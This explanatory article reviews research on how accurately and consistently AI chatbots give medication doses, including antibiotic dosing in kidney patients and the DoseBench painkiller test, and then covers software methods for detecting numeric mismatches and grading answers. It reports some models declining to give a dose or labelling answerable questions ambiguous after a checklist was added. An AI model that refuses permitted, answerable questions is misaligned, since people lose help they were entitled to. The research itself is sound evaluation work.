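The kidneys clear many antibiotics from the blood, so the right dose depends on how well the kidneys work. Hambrick and colleagues wrote three cases of increasing difficulty. A 25-year-old woman with severe kidney injury needed the antibiotic cefepime. An 11-year-old boy needed the same drug while a machine continuously filtered his blood. A 2-year-old girl on a filtering machine with a very high flow needed a different antibiotic, meropenem.

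Between July 22 and September 30, 2025, six investigators each put the three cases to ChatGPT, Claude, Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals that draws on medical literature. They used the free versions, except that two investigators had Copilot through their institutions. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

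Before questioning the AI tools, the investigators reviewed the literature and agreed on suitable doses. They counted an answer as fully concordant if its dose, interval and infusion time all matched theirs, and as partly concordant if only the total daily dose matched. Agreement ranged from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence and averaged 63%.

These percentages depend on which drug reference the answers are compared with. The investigators also compared them with Lexicomp, which many hospitals use, and Claude's agreement fell from 69% to 28%. OpenEvidence still had the highest agreement, at 72%, and Gemini the lowest, at 6%.

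### How far repeated answers differed

To test consistency, each investigator gave the three cases to one chatbot three times, opening a new browser session each time. Hambrick and colleagues then measured the spread of the daily doses relative to the lowest:

*percent variation = (highest dose − lowest dose) ÷ lowest dose × 100*

Doses of 200 mg and 2,000 mg give a variation of 900%. The fold difference, which is the larger dose divided by the smaller, is easier to picture. Dividing the percent variation by 100 and then adding 1 gives the fold difference, so a variation of 900% is a tenfold difference.

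| Chatbot | Agreement with literature | Repeated pairs that differed | Average percent variation | Average fold difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 25% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Claude | 69% | 92% | 108% | 2.1 |
| Copilot | 69% | 50% | 126% | 2.3 |
| Gemini | 28% | 75% | 248% | 3.5 |
| Perplexity | 69% | 50% | 263% | 3.6 |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 83% | 469% | 5.7 |

Three answers make three pairs, and the researchers report how many pairs were identical on average. The third column shows the share that differed, calculated from that average. Some of those pairs may have differed only in how often to give the drug, not in the daily amount.

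How often a chatbot changes its answer is a poor guide to how much the answer changes. Perplexity's doses matched exactly in half of the pairs and Claude's almost never did, but Perplexity's varied more than twice as much. Claude's variation figure of 108% excludes the runs in which it declined to give a dose.

The averages come from very little data. The average numbers of identical pairs are all multiples of a quarter, so each chatbot's results probably cover only four doses, one for each case and one for a follow-up question about the 2-year-old. The largest variation in the study was 1,000%, an elevenfold difference, and one such result would add 250 percentage points to an average of four results. Hambrick and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and did no formal statistical tests.

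The questions may have caused some of the variation. Each asked for a dose that would keep the drug above two targets: the lowest concentration that stops the bacteria growing, and four times that concentration. A chatbot that used the lower target in one run and the higher one in the next could give very different doses, each answering part of the question.

Even so, some answers were potentially dangerous. Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who was producing no urine. Too much cefepime can damage the nervous system, and too little may fail to control the infection.

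Readers could not use the chatbots' warnings to tell good answers from bad ones. All 18 of Claude's first answers mentioned uncertainty, and none of ChatGPT's did. But Copilot and Perplexity matched the literature as often as Claude, even though Copilot gave a warning in only 1 of its 18 answers and Perplexity in 6 of its 18.

### A tenfold error in the units

One of Claude's answers about the 2-year-old contained two separate mistakes. The girl weighed 10 kg, and Claude recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day as a continuous infusion. It gave the equivalent rate as 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. To convert a daily dose to that unit, divide by the child's weight and then by 24 hours:

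*320 ÷ 10 ÷ 24 = 1.3 mg/kg/h*

*400 ÷ 10 ÷ 24 = 1.7 mg/kg/h*

The stated rate was therefore ten times too high. Claude probably divided by 24 but not by the child's weight, since 320 ÷ 24 is 13.3 and 400 ÷ 24 is 16.7. Those numbers are correct in milligrams per hour for the whole child, but Claude labelled them milligrams per kilogram per hour.

The daily dose was also wrong, but it was too low. The literature supports 80 to 120 mg per kilogram a day, which is 800 to 1,200 mg for this child. Claude's 320 to 400 mg is at most half of that. Someone who used the hourly rate instead would give 3,120 to 4,080 mg a day, at least 2.6 times the top of the range. Correcting the units would make the answer internally consistent, but the dose would still be too low.

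Earlier in the same answer, Claude had correctly adjusted the machine's flow for the child's body size. Hambrick and colleagues warn that equations like these can make a wrong dose look convincing. ChatGPT used equations most often, yet its doses varied the most.

### Everyday questions about painkillers

Most people who ask a chatbot about doses have a simple question, such as whether they can take another tablet. DoseBench, a test by Kousar and colleagues, has 230 questions of this kind about paracetamol and ibuprofen for adults. The researchers took 145 from Reddit, adapted 77 from existing collections and wrote 8 themselves.

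Two annotators checked each proposed dose against the single-dose, timing and 24-hour limits on US product labels. They found 74 doses permitted and 114 prohibited. The other 42 questions lacked necessary information or called for a clinician's judgement. For example, one person asked about taking another 500 mg of paracetamol because the first 500 mg hadn't worked well enough, but didn't say when they had taken the first dose.

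Eight language models answered every question five times with "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". Kousar and colleagues took the most common of the five answers as the model's final answer, and counted ties as wrong. They measured consistency as the share of the five answers that matched the most common one, so four "yes" answers and one "no" would score 80%. The lowest possible score is 40%, because with three options at least two of the five answers must match.

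Consistency ranged from 80.5% to 93.6%, but accuracy ranged only from 44.8% to 62.2%. Between 14.0% and 60.5% of the prohibited doses received a final answer of "yes", which the researchers call a false approval.

A program that always answered "no" would be right on 49.6% of the questions, the same as one of the eight models and better than another. It would also be perfectly consistent and never approve a prohibited dose, but it would give the wrong answer to everyone who could safely take a dose.

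DoseBench measures whether a model's decision changes between runs, even if the doses it gives vary, so its consistency scores are not comparable with the percent variation in the antibiotic test. For example, a model's output could include 3,000 mg in one run and 4,000 mg in the next, while the answer is "no" both times.

### How a model can be steadily wrong

Random sampling makes a model's answers vary, but a mistake in its method can affect every run. One Reddit user asked about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, approved this because the total of 4,000 mg was within the general daily limit. It did not check the single dose, which was twice the 1,000 mg limit in DoseBench. A model that always checks only the daily total will repeat this error.

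When asked about taking 1,500 mg at once, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered no and gave 1,000 mg as the usual maximum single dose, so it did not simply lack the rule. It rated its confidence at 9 out of 10 in both answers.

GPT-5.6-terra, the newest model in the test, had almost the same accuracy and consistency as GPT-4o-mini but made very different mistakes.

| Result | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6-terra |
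|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| Correct final answers | 125 of 230 | 126 of 230 |
| Prohibited doses approved | 55 of 114 | 17 of 114 |
| Permitted doses approved | 65 of 74 | 38 of 74 |
| "Ambiguous" questions recognised | 4 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Both models correctly rejected about half of the prohibited doses. GPT-4o-mini approved most of the others, while GPT-5.6-terra usually called the question ambiguous. Calling it ambiguous is safer than approving a prohibited dose, but GPT-5.6-terra also failed to approve 36 doses that the labels permit.

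Confidence was little help in finding the errors. GPT-5.6-terra's average confidence was 9.2 out of 10 for correct answers and 8.6 for incorrect ones.

Both GPT-5 models in DoseBench would probably do better in normal use. Kousar and colleagues set the models' reasoning effort to "none", so the models did not reason at length before answering, and they could explain each decision in only one or two sentences. Working step by step should help most on questions that involve several earlier doses.

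### What a checklist and a fact sheet changed

Kousar and colleagues also tried two additions to the prompt. One was a one-sentence checklist covering the strength, the proposed and earlier doses, the time since the last dose, the 24-hour total and whether anything important was missing. The other was a fact sheet with the limits and warnings for each product. The table shows the median change across the eight models, in percentage points.

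| Addition | Accuracy | False approvals | "Ambiguous" questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | −0.2 | −9.2 | +25.0 |
| Fact sheet | +3.7 | 0.0 | −13.1 |
| Both | +3.0 | −6.1 | −2.4 |

With the checklist, every model approved fewer prohibited doses and recognised more of the questions that lacked information. But half of the models became less accurate overall, because they also called answerable questions ambiguous. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4-mini stopped approving prohibited doses and recognised 40 of the 42 ambiguous questions, but was right on only 31 of the other 188.

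The trade-off did not occur in Qwen2.5-32B, the largest open model tested, which improved on all three measures with the checklist. Its accuracy rose from 57.8% to 63.0%.

The fact sheet made every model more accurate, which suggests that some errors occurred because the models lacked a limit or failed to retrieve it. GPT-5.6-terra improved the most, from 54.8% to 67.0%, the highest accuracy in the study. However, six models became worse at detecting missing information. Qwen2.5-7B identified 14 of the 42 ambiguous questions without the sheet but only one with it. The sheet may make a question look answerable even when details are missing, such as when someone took their last tablet.

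Together, the two additions reduced false approvals for seven models and raised accuracy for seven, but false approvals still ranged from 10.5% to 51.8%.

Applying the rules with ordinary software was even harder. Kousar and colleagues wrote a program that searched each question for the drug, dose and timing, then compared them with fixed limits. People describe their doses in too many ways for a simple program to follow, and this one could process only 38 of the 230 questions, mostly because it could not extract the timing. It answered 13 of those 38 correctly.

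### Why answers for older patients looked more consistent

Another study of kidney patients seems to contradict the antibiotic test. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) found chatbots' answers "highly reproducible". The researchers entered the kidney function, medicines and current doses of 100 patients at a German hospital for older people, and asked whether any dose should change. The patients took an average of 11 medicines each.

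The researchers gave every case to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and the research tool Scite in both English and German, then repeated everything eight days later, for a total of 1,600 answers. They collected the answers in October 2024, so the models were older than those in the antibiotic test.

Quality scores for individual answers ranged from −19.0% to 95.2%, out of a possible 100%. Scores could be negative because the researchers deducted points for faults such as unnecessary information. ChatGPT had the highest median score, 76.2% in English, and Gemini the lowest, 42.9% in German. For three of the four chatbots, scores fell significantly as kidney function worsened. Overall scores did not change significantly between the two dates.

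The results probably differ mainly because Hambrick and colleagues compared doses, while Barbonus and colleagues compared quality scores. Only 8 of the 21 points in the quality score depend on whether the dose advice is correct and accurate. Most of the rest are for completeness and references. Suppose the right advice is to leave a dose unchanged, but a chatbot recommends halving it when asked one week and stopping the drug when asked again the next. Both answers could earn the same low score, although a patient would take a different amount depending on which one they followed.

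Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. If one patient's score rises from 60% to 80% and another's falls from 80% to 60%, the average stays the same. The statistical test was for a shift in the average, so it would not have detected this. However, one component, correct dose advice, did shift between the two dates, with Gemini's English answers for patients on 10 to 14 medicines differing by 16.9%.

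The questions also differed in whether they gave a current dose. The German prompts listed one for every drug, so a chatbot could recommend no change. That was probably often correct, since 67 of the 100 patients had normal or only slightly reduced kidney function. The antibiotic questions gave no current dose, and every patient had a severe kidney problem. Without a listed dose or much published evidence to go on, a chatbot had many more plausible doses to choose from.

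The number of repeats would also have affected the results. Hambrick and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest of three answers, which tends to be larger than the gap between two. The age of the models is a less likely explanation, because the older models gave steadier answers.

A Thai study supports the idea that a wrong answer can be stable. For *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* (2025), Pornwattanakavee, Leelakanok and colleagues collected 76 questions about medicines that the public had posted online. They put the questions to the three chatbots in March 2025 and repeated 19 of them after 1, 7 and 14 days. Pharmacists scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for correctness, completeness and risk.

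The scores hardly changed, and questions that a chatbot first answered incorrectly kept getting incorrect answers. For every question, the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, was below 2%. On a three-point scale, that means the scores were effectively identical, since one drop from 2 points to 1 among three answers would give a coefficient of about 35%. But as in the German study, stable scores do not prove that the doses stayed the same. Pornwattanakavee and colleagues also covered subjects such as pharmacy law and drug identification, so many of their questions did not ask for a dose.

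### OpenEvidence's good averages and dangerous errors

OpenEvidence gave the most accurate and consistent answers in the antibiotic test and also did well in a test of long-acting antipsychotic injections. According to Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026), Surbaugh and Moeller asked four AI tools how to start these drugs and what to do after a missed dose. OpenEvidence was 95% accurate, compared with 40% for ChatGPT. Most of the tools' errors were about missed doses.

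The 95% corresponds to one wrong answer in about 20. With so few questions, the result is compatible with an error rate anywhere from below 1% to about 25%.

A single error can still be serious. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues in which OpenEvidence gave a dangerously high dose of a heart medication. It also answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply. Bergsbaken advises clinicians to use AI tools alongside other resources.

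These findings are consistent with the good test results, because a tool can be right nearly every time and still occasionally recommend a dangerous dose. The company reports more than 200 million clinical consultations, according to Pharmacy Times. If only one in 10,000 of them had included a dangerous dose, that would be more than 20,000 cases. The true rate is unknown, and many consultations do not involve a dose.

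OpenEvidence's sources may explain some of its advantage over general chatbots. In the antibiotic test, all 18 of its first answers cited real papers that suited the patient's age and condition. Perplexity gave citations in 15 of 18 answers, and they were just as reliable, but its doses varied far more. Finding the right paper is therefore not enough to make a chatbot give the same dose each time.

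### Evidence on newer models

Evidence on the models people use in late 2026 is weaker. GPT-5.6-terra is the newest model in the tests described here that have published scores, and OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models. Newer models may know more of the dosing limits, but DoseBench suggests that this alone would not solve the problem, because the models it tested still made many errors when given the limits.

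Doximity, which makes AI tools for clinicians, published its own test in October. Hughes reports in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (2026) that the company found frequent dosing errors in general AI models and better results from its new dose-checking tool. Doximity has a commercial interest in that result, so an independent test of the same models would be stronger evidence.

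## How can software tell that two quantities disagree?

Software can compare two quantities by turning each into a range, converting both ranges to the same unit and checking whether they share any value. Before that, the software has to find the numbers, interpret phrases such as "a few weeks" and check that both answers are about the same thing, which is harder than the arithmetic.

### The comparison, step by step

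1. Find every quantity in each answer, including those written in words ("twice a day") or in a table.
2. Record its value or range, unit, subject and condition. For a paracetamol limit, the subject might be the most an adult should take in 24 hours, and the condition might be Extra Strength Tylenol in the United States.
3. Convert both quantities to the same unit.
4. Check that both answer the same question under the same conditions.
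5. Compare the two ranges.
6. Label the pair as equal, nested, overlapping, separate or not comparable.

A single number counts as a range whose two ends are the same. Two ranges, *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, share at least one value if the larger lower bound does not exceed the smaller upper bound:

*max(a, c) ≤ min(b, d)*

The ranges 5–10 days and 7–14 days overlap because the larger lower bound, 7, is less than the smaller upper bound, 10. The ranges 5–10 days and 12–14 days are separate because the larger lower bound, 12, is greater than the smaller upper bound, 10.

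| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both ends match | 7 days and 1 week |
| Nested | One range lies inside the other | 7 days and 5–10 days |
| Overlapping | The ranges share some values, but each has values the other lacks | 5–10 days and 7–14 days |
| Separate | The ranges share no value | 5–10 days and 12–14 days |
| Not comparable | The subjects or conditions differ | A 7-day rash and a 7-day course of tablets |

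Equal and nested ranges also pass the overlap test, so the software should check for those labels first.

Step 4 prevents false alarms. The two ages in the baby cereal example don't overlap, but they describe different stages of feeding. Answers often omit the condition, for example by giving 4,000 mg as a daily limit without naming a product. The software can either label the pair not comparable or compare the numbers anyway and mark the condition as unknown. Comparing them suits a study of what readers see, because readers don't know the condition either.

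To compare upper limits such as "no more than 3,000 mg" and "no more than 4,000 mg", a program should treat the limits themselves, 3,000 and 4,000, as single numbers. If it converted them to the ranges 0–3,000 mg and 0–4,000 mg, the second range would contain the first. The same happens with any two different upper limits, so a program that looked only for ranges that don't overlap would never find a disagreement between them.

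With three or more answers, the software has to compare every pair because overlap is not transitive. For example, 5–8 days overlaps 7–12 days, and 7–12 days overlaps 10–14 days, but 5–8 days does not overlap 10–14 days. Stricter logical definitions of consistency include transitivity. Hu and colleagues chose a looser definition for their audit because it is closer to how people judge whether two answers agree.

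### How large is the difference, and does it matter?

The label shows whether two quantities differ, and the fold difference shows by how much:

*fold difference = larger quantity ÷ smaller quantity*

Limits of 4,000 mg and 3,000 mg differ by a factor of 1.33.

The fold difference is undefined if the smaller quantity is zero, and it is meaningless for calendar dates. The years 1933 and 1955 have a fold difference of 1.01, but the relevant difference is 22 years. For two ranges, the result depends on which ends the software compares, so a study should state which ends it used.

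A tolerance is a difference small enough to ignore. It is justified when the difference comes from rounding, unit conversion or a word such as "about". For example, the Government of Canada rounded 3,900 mg of paracetamol to 4,000 mg, a difference of about 2.5%. A tolerance is not justified when each number is exact and has its own meaning. The American limits for Extra Strength and Regular Strength Tylenol, 3,000 mg and 3,250 mg, differ by less than 8%, so a 10% tolerance would treat them as the same even though they apply to different products.

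The right tolerance depends on the type of quantity. "One month" and "four weeks" differ by about 7%, but few readers would see them as conflicting recovery times. Researchers should choose tolerances before they see the results, because widening a tolerance can reduce the number of mismatches.

Software can sometimes compare a less precise answer without a tolerance by treating it as a range. For example, "April 1912" becomes April 1 to April 30, 1912, which includes April 10, 1912.

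### "How long does baby acne last?"

In the audit, Google's AI Overview gave "within a few weeks or months" as the typical time for baby acne to clear up, while the featured snippet gave "a few days to a couple of weeks". Hu and colleagues labelled the pair a numeric mismatch.

Neither answer contains a digit, so the software has to interpret the words. The table treats a month as 30 days and "a couple" as 2 throughout, and varies only how the software interprets "a few" and "within".

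| Interpretation | Overview | Snippet | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A few" means 3 | 21–90 days | 3–14 days | Separate |
| "A few" means 2 | 14–60 days | 2–14 days | Overlapping, at 14 days only |
| "A few" means 3, and "within" sets no minimum | 0–90 days | 0–14 days | Nested |

The verdict also depends on what counts as a mismatch. The pair is a mismatch under all three interpretations if any difference counts, but only under the first if the ranges must not overlap. The audit's codebook has wording that supports either rule, so we cannot tell from its label which one the coders applied here.

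"A few" usually means more than "a couple", which favours the first interpretation. But "within" normally sets only a latest time, and acne that cleared in five days would fit both answers. According to the snippet, acne could also clear faster, which again suggests that the snippet's lower figure is not a minimum.

The nested label doesn't show the difference that matters most to a parent, how long the acne might last. The longest times, 90 and 14 days, differ by a factor of 6.4, while the nearest endpoints in the first row, 21 and 14 days, differ by a factor of only 1.5.

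No single number for "a few" will suit every answer, so software can run the comparison with several reasonable values and mark the pairs whose label changes. A person can then check those pairs, or the researchers can report how much the mismatch rate depends on them.

### An ibuprofen label that seems to disagree with itself

The label for Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, gives an adult dose of one 200 mg tablet every 4 to 6 hours, or two tablets if one does not work. According to the summary by Kousar and colleagues, the limit is 6 tablets, or 1,200 mg, in 24 hours. Someone who took two tablets every 6 hours for a whole day would exceed it:

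*400 mg × (24 ÷ 6) = 1,600 mg*

The dosing interval and the daily limit on a drug label do not contradict each other. The interval is the shortest wait between two doses, the limit caps the total for the day, and both apply at once, as they do for Extra Strength Tylenol. Software that converts both instructions to milligrams per day would still find 1,600 and 1,200, classify them as separate and report a mismatch within the label.

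Suppose someone takes 400 mg at 8 a.m., 2 p.m. and 8 p.m., 6 hours apart. These doses reach the cap of 1,200 mg. The table shows whether another 400 mg would be within both rules.

| Time of next dose | Hours since last dose | Total in 24 hours | 6-hour wait met? | Within cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 p.m. | 3 | 1,600 mg | No | No |
| 2 a.m. | 6 | 1,600 mg | Yes | No |
| 8 a.m. | 12 | 1,200 mg | Yes | Yes |

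The total covers the previous 24 hours, so it does not reset at midnight. A program that restarted the count each day would wrongly approve the dose at 2 a.m. By 8 a.m., the first dose is exactly 24 hours old and no longer counts under the rule Kousar and colleagues used for DoseBench.

Software should therefore record the single dose, the interval and the cap as different types of quantity, and compare only quantities of the same type. If one answer gives "400 mg every 6 hours" and another gives "no more than 1,200 mg a day", the software should not compare the two figures directly. It can still calculate the daily total that the first answer implies and warn that this answer leaves out the cap. But if an answer gives 1,600 mg as the daily maximum, it conflicts with the 1,200 mg figure because both are caps.

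Converting every dose to a daily total can also hide real differences. 200 mg every 4 hours, 400 mg three times a day and 600 mg twice a day all add up to 1,200 mg a day. But a 600 mg dose is three tablets, and the label allows at most two at a time.

### Extracting numbers with rules

Rule-based software searches for fixed patterns, such as a number followed by "mg" or a number between "every" and "hours". It needs little computing power, gives the same result each time and makes it easy to see which rule produced a verdict.

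This method struggles with the variety of ordinary language. The program that Kousar and colleagues wrote for DoseBench could not parse 189 of the 230 questions, and in 162 of those it failed to extract the timing. The dosing rules were clear enough for people to apply, since two annotators working separately gave the same label to 222 of the 230 questions.

The program tested the interval between doses and the 24-hour total. But whenever the label gave a recommended dose, the program used it in place of the dose in the question, so it could not reject a single dose for being too large. This may explain some of its wrong answers.

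AI-written answers tend to use standard phrases, such as "every 6 hours", more than people's questions do, so the same patterns would probably find more of the numbers in the answers. The DoseBench result shows that extraction can fail, but it doesn't measure how well rules would compare two search answers.

### Training a model to detect contradiction

Developers can also train a model on pairs of sentences that people have labelled as contradictory or compatible. The model learns which differences matter, so nobody has to write a pattern for each phrase.

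Researchers have treated numeric mismatches as a distinct sign of contradiction since at least 2008. Hu and colleagues credit a paper from that year by De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, which listed them among the relatively obvious signs, along with negation and antonyms such as "safe" and "unsafe". The more complex signs include differences in sentence structure and conflicts that only general knowledge can reveal. Hu and colleagues followed a later definition by Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023) for the audit's numeric category.

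Different numbers are an obvious sign of disagreement when two sentences are otherwise the same, as in "the course lasts 7 days" and "the course lasts 10 days". They are a much less obvious sign in medical advice. A model that had learned to react to different digits could wrongly flag the two ibuprofen instructions as conflicting. It could also miss a conflict between "250 mg" and "5 ml", because comparing them requires knowing the strength of the syrup.

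Hu and colleagues labelled their pairs by hand, so their audit gives no accuracy figure for trained models on numbers. The nearest recent result is from Khatri and colleagues, who tested specialised classifiers and found that the best was right on about two-thirds of queries. But that test covered answers of every kind, and the classifiers had to identify why sources differed, which is harder than detecting that two numbers differ.

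### Using a language model as a judge

A general language model can check whether two answers conflict. It can often interpret "a couple of weeks" without a special rule, or recognise that two doses are for different products. But it may give a different result on another day, or rely on what it learned in training instead of the text it was given. Hu and colleagues used human coders partly because an earlier study of AI search had found only a moderate correlation (0.62) between a model's judgements and people's.

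A strict rule for numbers can make an AI judge's task clearer. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 17,223 questions about 700 US prescription drug labels. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, compares each answer with a reference answer from the label and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A missing or incorrect number, such as a dose, frequency or threshold, is a critical error that makes the whole answer incorrect. The rules allow paraphrases that keep the clinical meaning, which should include "0.5 g" for "500 mg".

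The rule works only if the reference contains the number that matters. Xiong and colleagues warn that a judge could also penalise an answer for being more complete than its reference. For example, if the reference gives one dose and the answer correctly gives two for different groups of patients, the judge might treat the extra dose as unsupported.

In a small check, the judge agreed with the human consensus on 15 of 19 factual answers (79%). In all four disagreements, people accepted the answer and the judge rejected it. On questions that required two sections of a label, the judge agreed on 11 of 15 (73%). These samples included answers without numbers, so its accuracy on doses alone could be higher or lower.

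The checker that Xu and colleagues used for AI Overviews agreed with people more often, on 98 of 100 verdicts, perhaps because a single claim is easier to judge than a whole answer.

Finding the right number in a long document is another source of error. Models answered 78–82% of factual questions correctly when Xiong and colleagues gave them only the relevant passages from a drug label. When the models were given the whole label, the average fell to 53%. Accuracy was lower for labels that were longer or had more tables, and doses often appear in tables. A checker that has to search a whole label for the correct dose could make similar mistakes.

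### Do medical graders notice a wrong dose?

Many medical tests score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the score falls when an answer contains a wrong dose.

First, o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered questions from three medical tests. Another model then planted one error in a copy of each answer. For a dosage error, it changed either an amount or a timing, such as how often to take a drug or for how long. If the answer stated the value more than once, the model had to change every mention to keep the copy consistent. The instructions give the example of shortening a course of anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, from 3 months to 3 weeks.

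Software and a language model screened the altered answers. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, then examined 117 pairs covering 13 types of error. They strongly agreed that the dosage errors could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

A language model graded the original and the altered answer separately, using the same rubric. The table shows the results for dosage errors.

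| Medical test | Pairs | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 146 | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
| LiveMedBench | 247 | 8.9% | 84.6% | 6.5% |
| HealthBench Professional | 193 | 3.6% | 92.7% | 3.6% |

Even on HealthBench, the wrong dose lowered the score in only about one pair in five, and in more than one pair in ten the altered answer scored higher. Farrow and colleagues combine these results into one measure:

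*discrimination = share of pairs in which the original scored higher + ½ × share of ties*

A value of 1 means the original always scored higher, and 0.5 is chance. The values for dosage errors were 0.54, 0.51 and 0.50, and none was significantly above chance.

The main reason is that most rubrics did not mention the drug whose dose had changed. On HealthBench, 72% of the questions with a planted dosage error had no relevant criterion, compared with 24% of those with an error that told a patient to wait when they needed urgent care. A doctor writing a rubric can foresee that chest pain may be urgent, but cannot list every dose that an answer might include.

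Discrimination for dosage errors was only slightly better on relevant criteria (0.62) than on unrelated ones (about 0.5). A criterion could count as relevant because it mentioned the drug, even if it did not give the correct dose.

Discrimination also varied somewhat with the grader. On a similar set of 154 pairs, it was 0.56 with GPT-4.1, 0.58 with GLM 5.2 and 0.63 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When GPT-4.1 regraded the HealthBench answers on another day, the outcome changed for 13% of pairs across all error types. This noise helps explain how an answer with a planted error could score higher than the original.

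### Telling the grader what to look for

Farrow and colleagues also tried a rubric that described each type of error. With it, GPT-4.1 still flagged a dosage error in only 30.8% of the altered answers, with false alarms in 1.4% of the originals. A general warning about wrong doses doesn't include the right dose, so the grader has to know it already.

A grader's training data can also be out of date. In a separate check, the researchers replaced invented studies in answers with 30 real ones published after 2024. GPT-4.1 still reported that evidence was fabricated in 29 of the 30 answers. A dose limit that changed after a model's training could cause the same false alarm.

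Checking claims with web searches caught more of the errors. GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, averaging about 36 claims per answer for the dosage pairs, and searched Google for evidence on each claim. The test used 36 dosage pairs in which the rubric had given both answers the same score. The system extracted the wrong dose or timing as a claim in 32 of the 36 altered answers and flagged it as unsupported in 30, or 83% of the 36.

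However, it flagged the corresponding text in 20 of the 36 originals (56%). Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been right. If all 20 were false alarms, then in an equal mix of original and altered answers, only 60% of the flags would point to a planted error. A mismatch rate based on such a checker would need correcting for missed errors and false alarms.

These graders had a harder task than comparing two answers, because they were given one answer at a time and had to detect that its dose was wrong. Software that compared the original with the altered answer would find 3 months in one and 3 weeks in the other, convert them to 90 and 21 days, and label them separate, though this would not show which was correct. Low detection rates for errors therefore do not imply that software is equally bad at finding mismatches.

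### What repeated sampling can and cannot detect

If there is only one system to test, software can use repeated sampling, which means asking the system the same question several times in new conversations and comparing the answers. This detects numbers that the model gives inconsistently, such as the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. The comparison should use the full procedure, because when two answers both contain "4", one may mean 4 hours and the other 4 tablets.

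The method depends on the wrong answer changing between runs. If a model gives the same wrong number with probability *p* each time, the chance that it does so in all *n* runs is:

*P(the same wrong answer every time) = pⁿ*

If each run independently has probability *p* of giving the same wrong number, then with *p* = 0.6, five runs would all give that number only 8% of the time, so at least one different answer would probably appear. With *p* = 0.95, all five would agree on the wrong number 77% of the time, and twenty runs would all agree on it 36% of the time. If *p* is 1, repeating the question will never reveal the error.

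Stable errors are common in DoseBench. Consistency was higher than accuracy for all eight models, by between 25 and 40 percentage points.

GPT-5.6-terra's final answer was wrong on 104 of the 230 questions. Its consistency averaged 93.6%, and any question on which the five runs disagreed has a consistency of at most 80%, so the runs can have disagreed on at most 74 questions. The model must therefore have given the same wrong answer all five times on at least 30 questions, and repeated sampling must have missed those errors. The true number is probably higher, because some of the disagreement was likely on questions it got right.

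Running the model again cannot correct a mistake in its method, such as GPT-4o-mini's failure to check the single dose. A different model might catch the error or make the same one. Comparing the dose with the product label is a stronger check because the label does not depend on what either model has learned.

Repeated sampling can also flag a false disagreement when a question has several correct answers, as with the daily limits for different paracetamol products. If each answer names its product, the software can label the pair not comparable. If neither does, it can ask the question again, naming the product, and check whether the answers still differ.

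## How can mismatches be counted across thousands of questions?

Researchers can count mismatches by collecting pairs of answers to a random sample of questions, using software to flag likely mismatches, and having people check enough pairs to correct for the software's errors. The mismatch rate depends heavily on which questions they sample and what they divide the count by. In the audit of baby care and pregnancy searches, the 60 or so mismatches amount to 18.7% of the pages that showed two answers, but only 4% of all the questions.

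### The procedure

1. Define the population, such as all questions about medicine doses that people in the United States typed into Google in one month.
2. Draw a random sample of questions from each question form.
3. Fix the location, device and language, and collect both answers at the same time.
4. Save the whole results page and the pages it cites.
5. Repeat each search at least once.
6. Run software that labels each pair of answers.
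7. Have people check a random sample of flagged pairs and a random sample of unflagged pairs, without seeing the software's labels.
8. Correct the rate for the software's errors, and report it with its denominator and an interval.

The population of searches matters because AI Overviews appear more often for some kinds than for others. Grossman and colleagues found them for 51.5% of ordinary searches from ORCAS but only 8.1% of trending ones. Among the trending searches that Xu and colleagues collected, overviews appeared for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other searches. A sample of popular topics can also make a system look too stable. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, results were less reproducible for small communities than for large ones.

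Researchers who sample equal numbers from each question form, as the audit did where it could, can correct the overall rate by weighting each form by its share of the population:

*overall rate = (share of form 1 × rate for form 1) + (share of form 2 × rate for form 2) + …*

In the audit, "when" questions (17% of those available) and questions with "how" plus an adjective or adverb (25%) would alone contribute about 18 percentage points to the weighted rate. This assumes Google shows both answers equally often for every question form.

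Keeping the device constant may matter more than keeping the city constant. In the repeated searches by Grossman and colleagues, the similarity between the sources of two overviews fell from 0.66 to 0.64 when the city changed, but to 0.55 when the device changed. Researchers who collect one system's answer on a phone and another's on a desktop computer could mistake the effect of the device for a difference between the systems.

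Saving the results pages lets researchers run checks they had not planned. Hu and colleagues stored each page as code and extracted the answers afterwards, so they could also examine the overviews that Google had hidden. Researchers also need to save the cited pages at the same time, before they change.

### What the denominator does

The table divides the audit's 60 or so whole-answer mismatches by four different totals.

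| Denominator | Number | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with both answers | 322 | 18.7% |
| Pages with a featured snippet | 490 | About 12% |
| Pages with an AI Overview | 1,272 | About 5% |
| All questions | 1,508 | About 4% |

The 18.7% estimates how often two answers on the same page differ. The 4% estimates how often someone who searches for one of these questions will find a numeric mismatch between those answers. Most of the other 96% of pages had only one of the answers or neither, so 96% is not the rate at which Google's two features agree.

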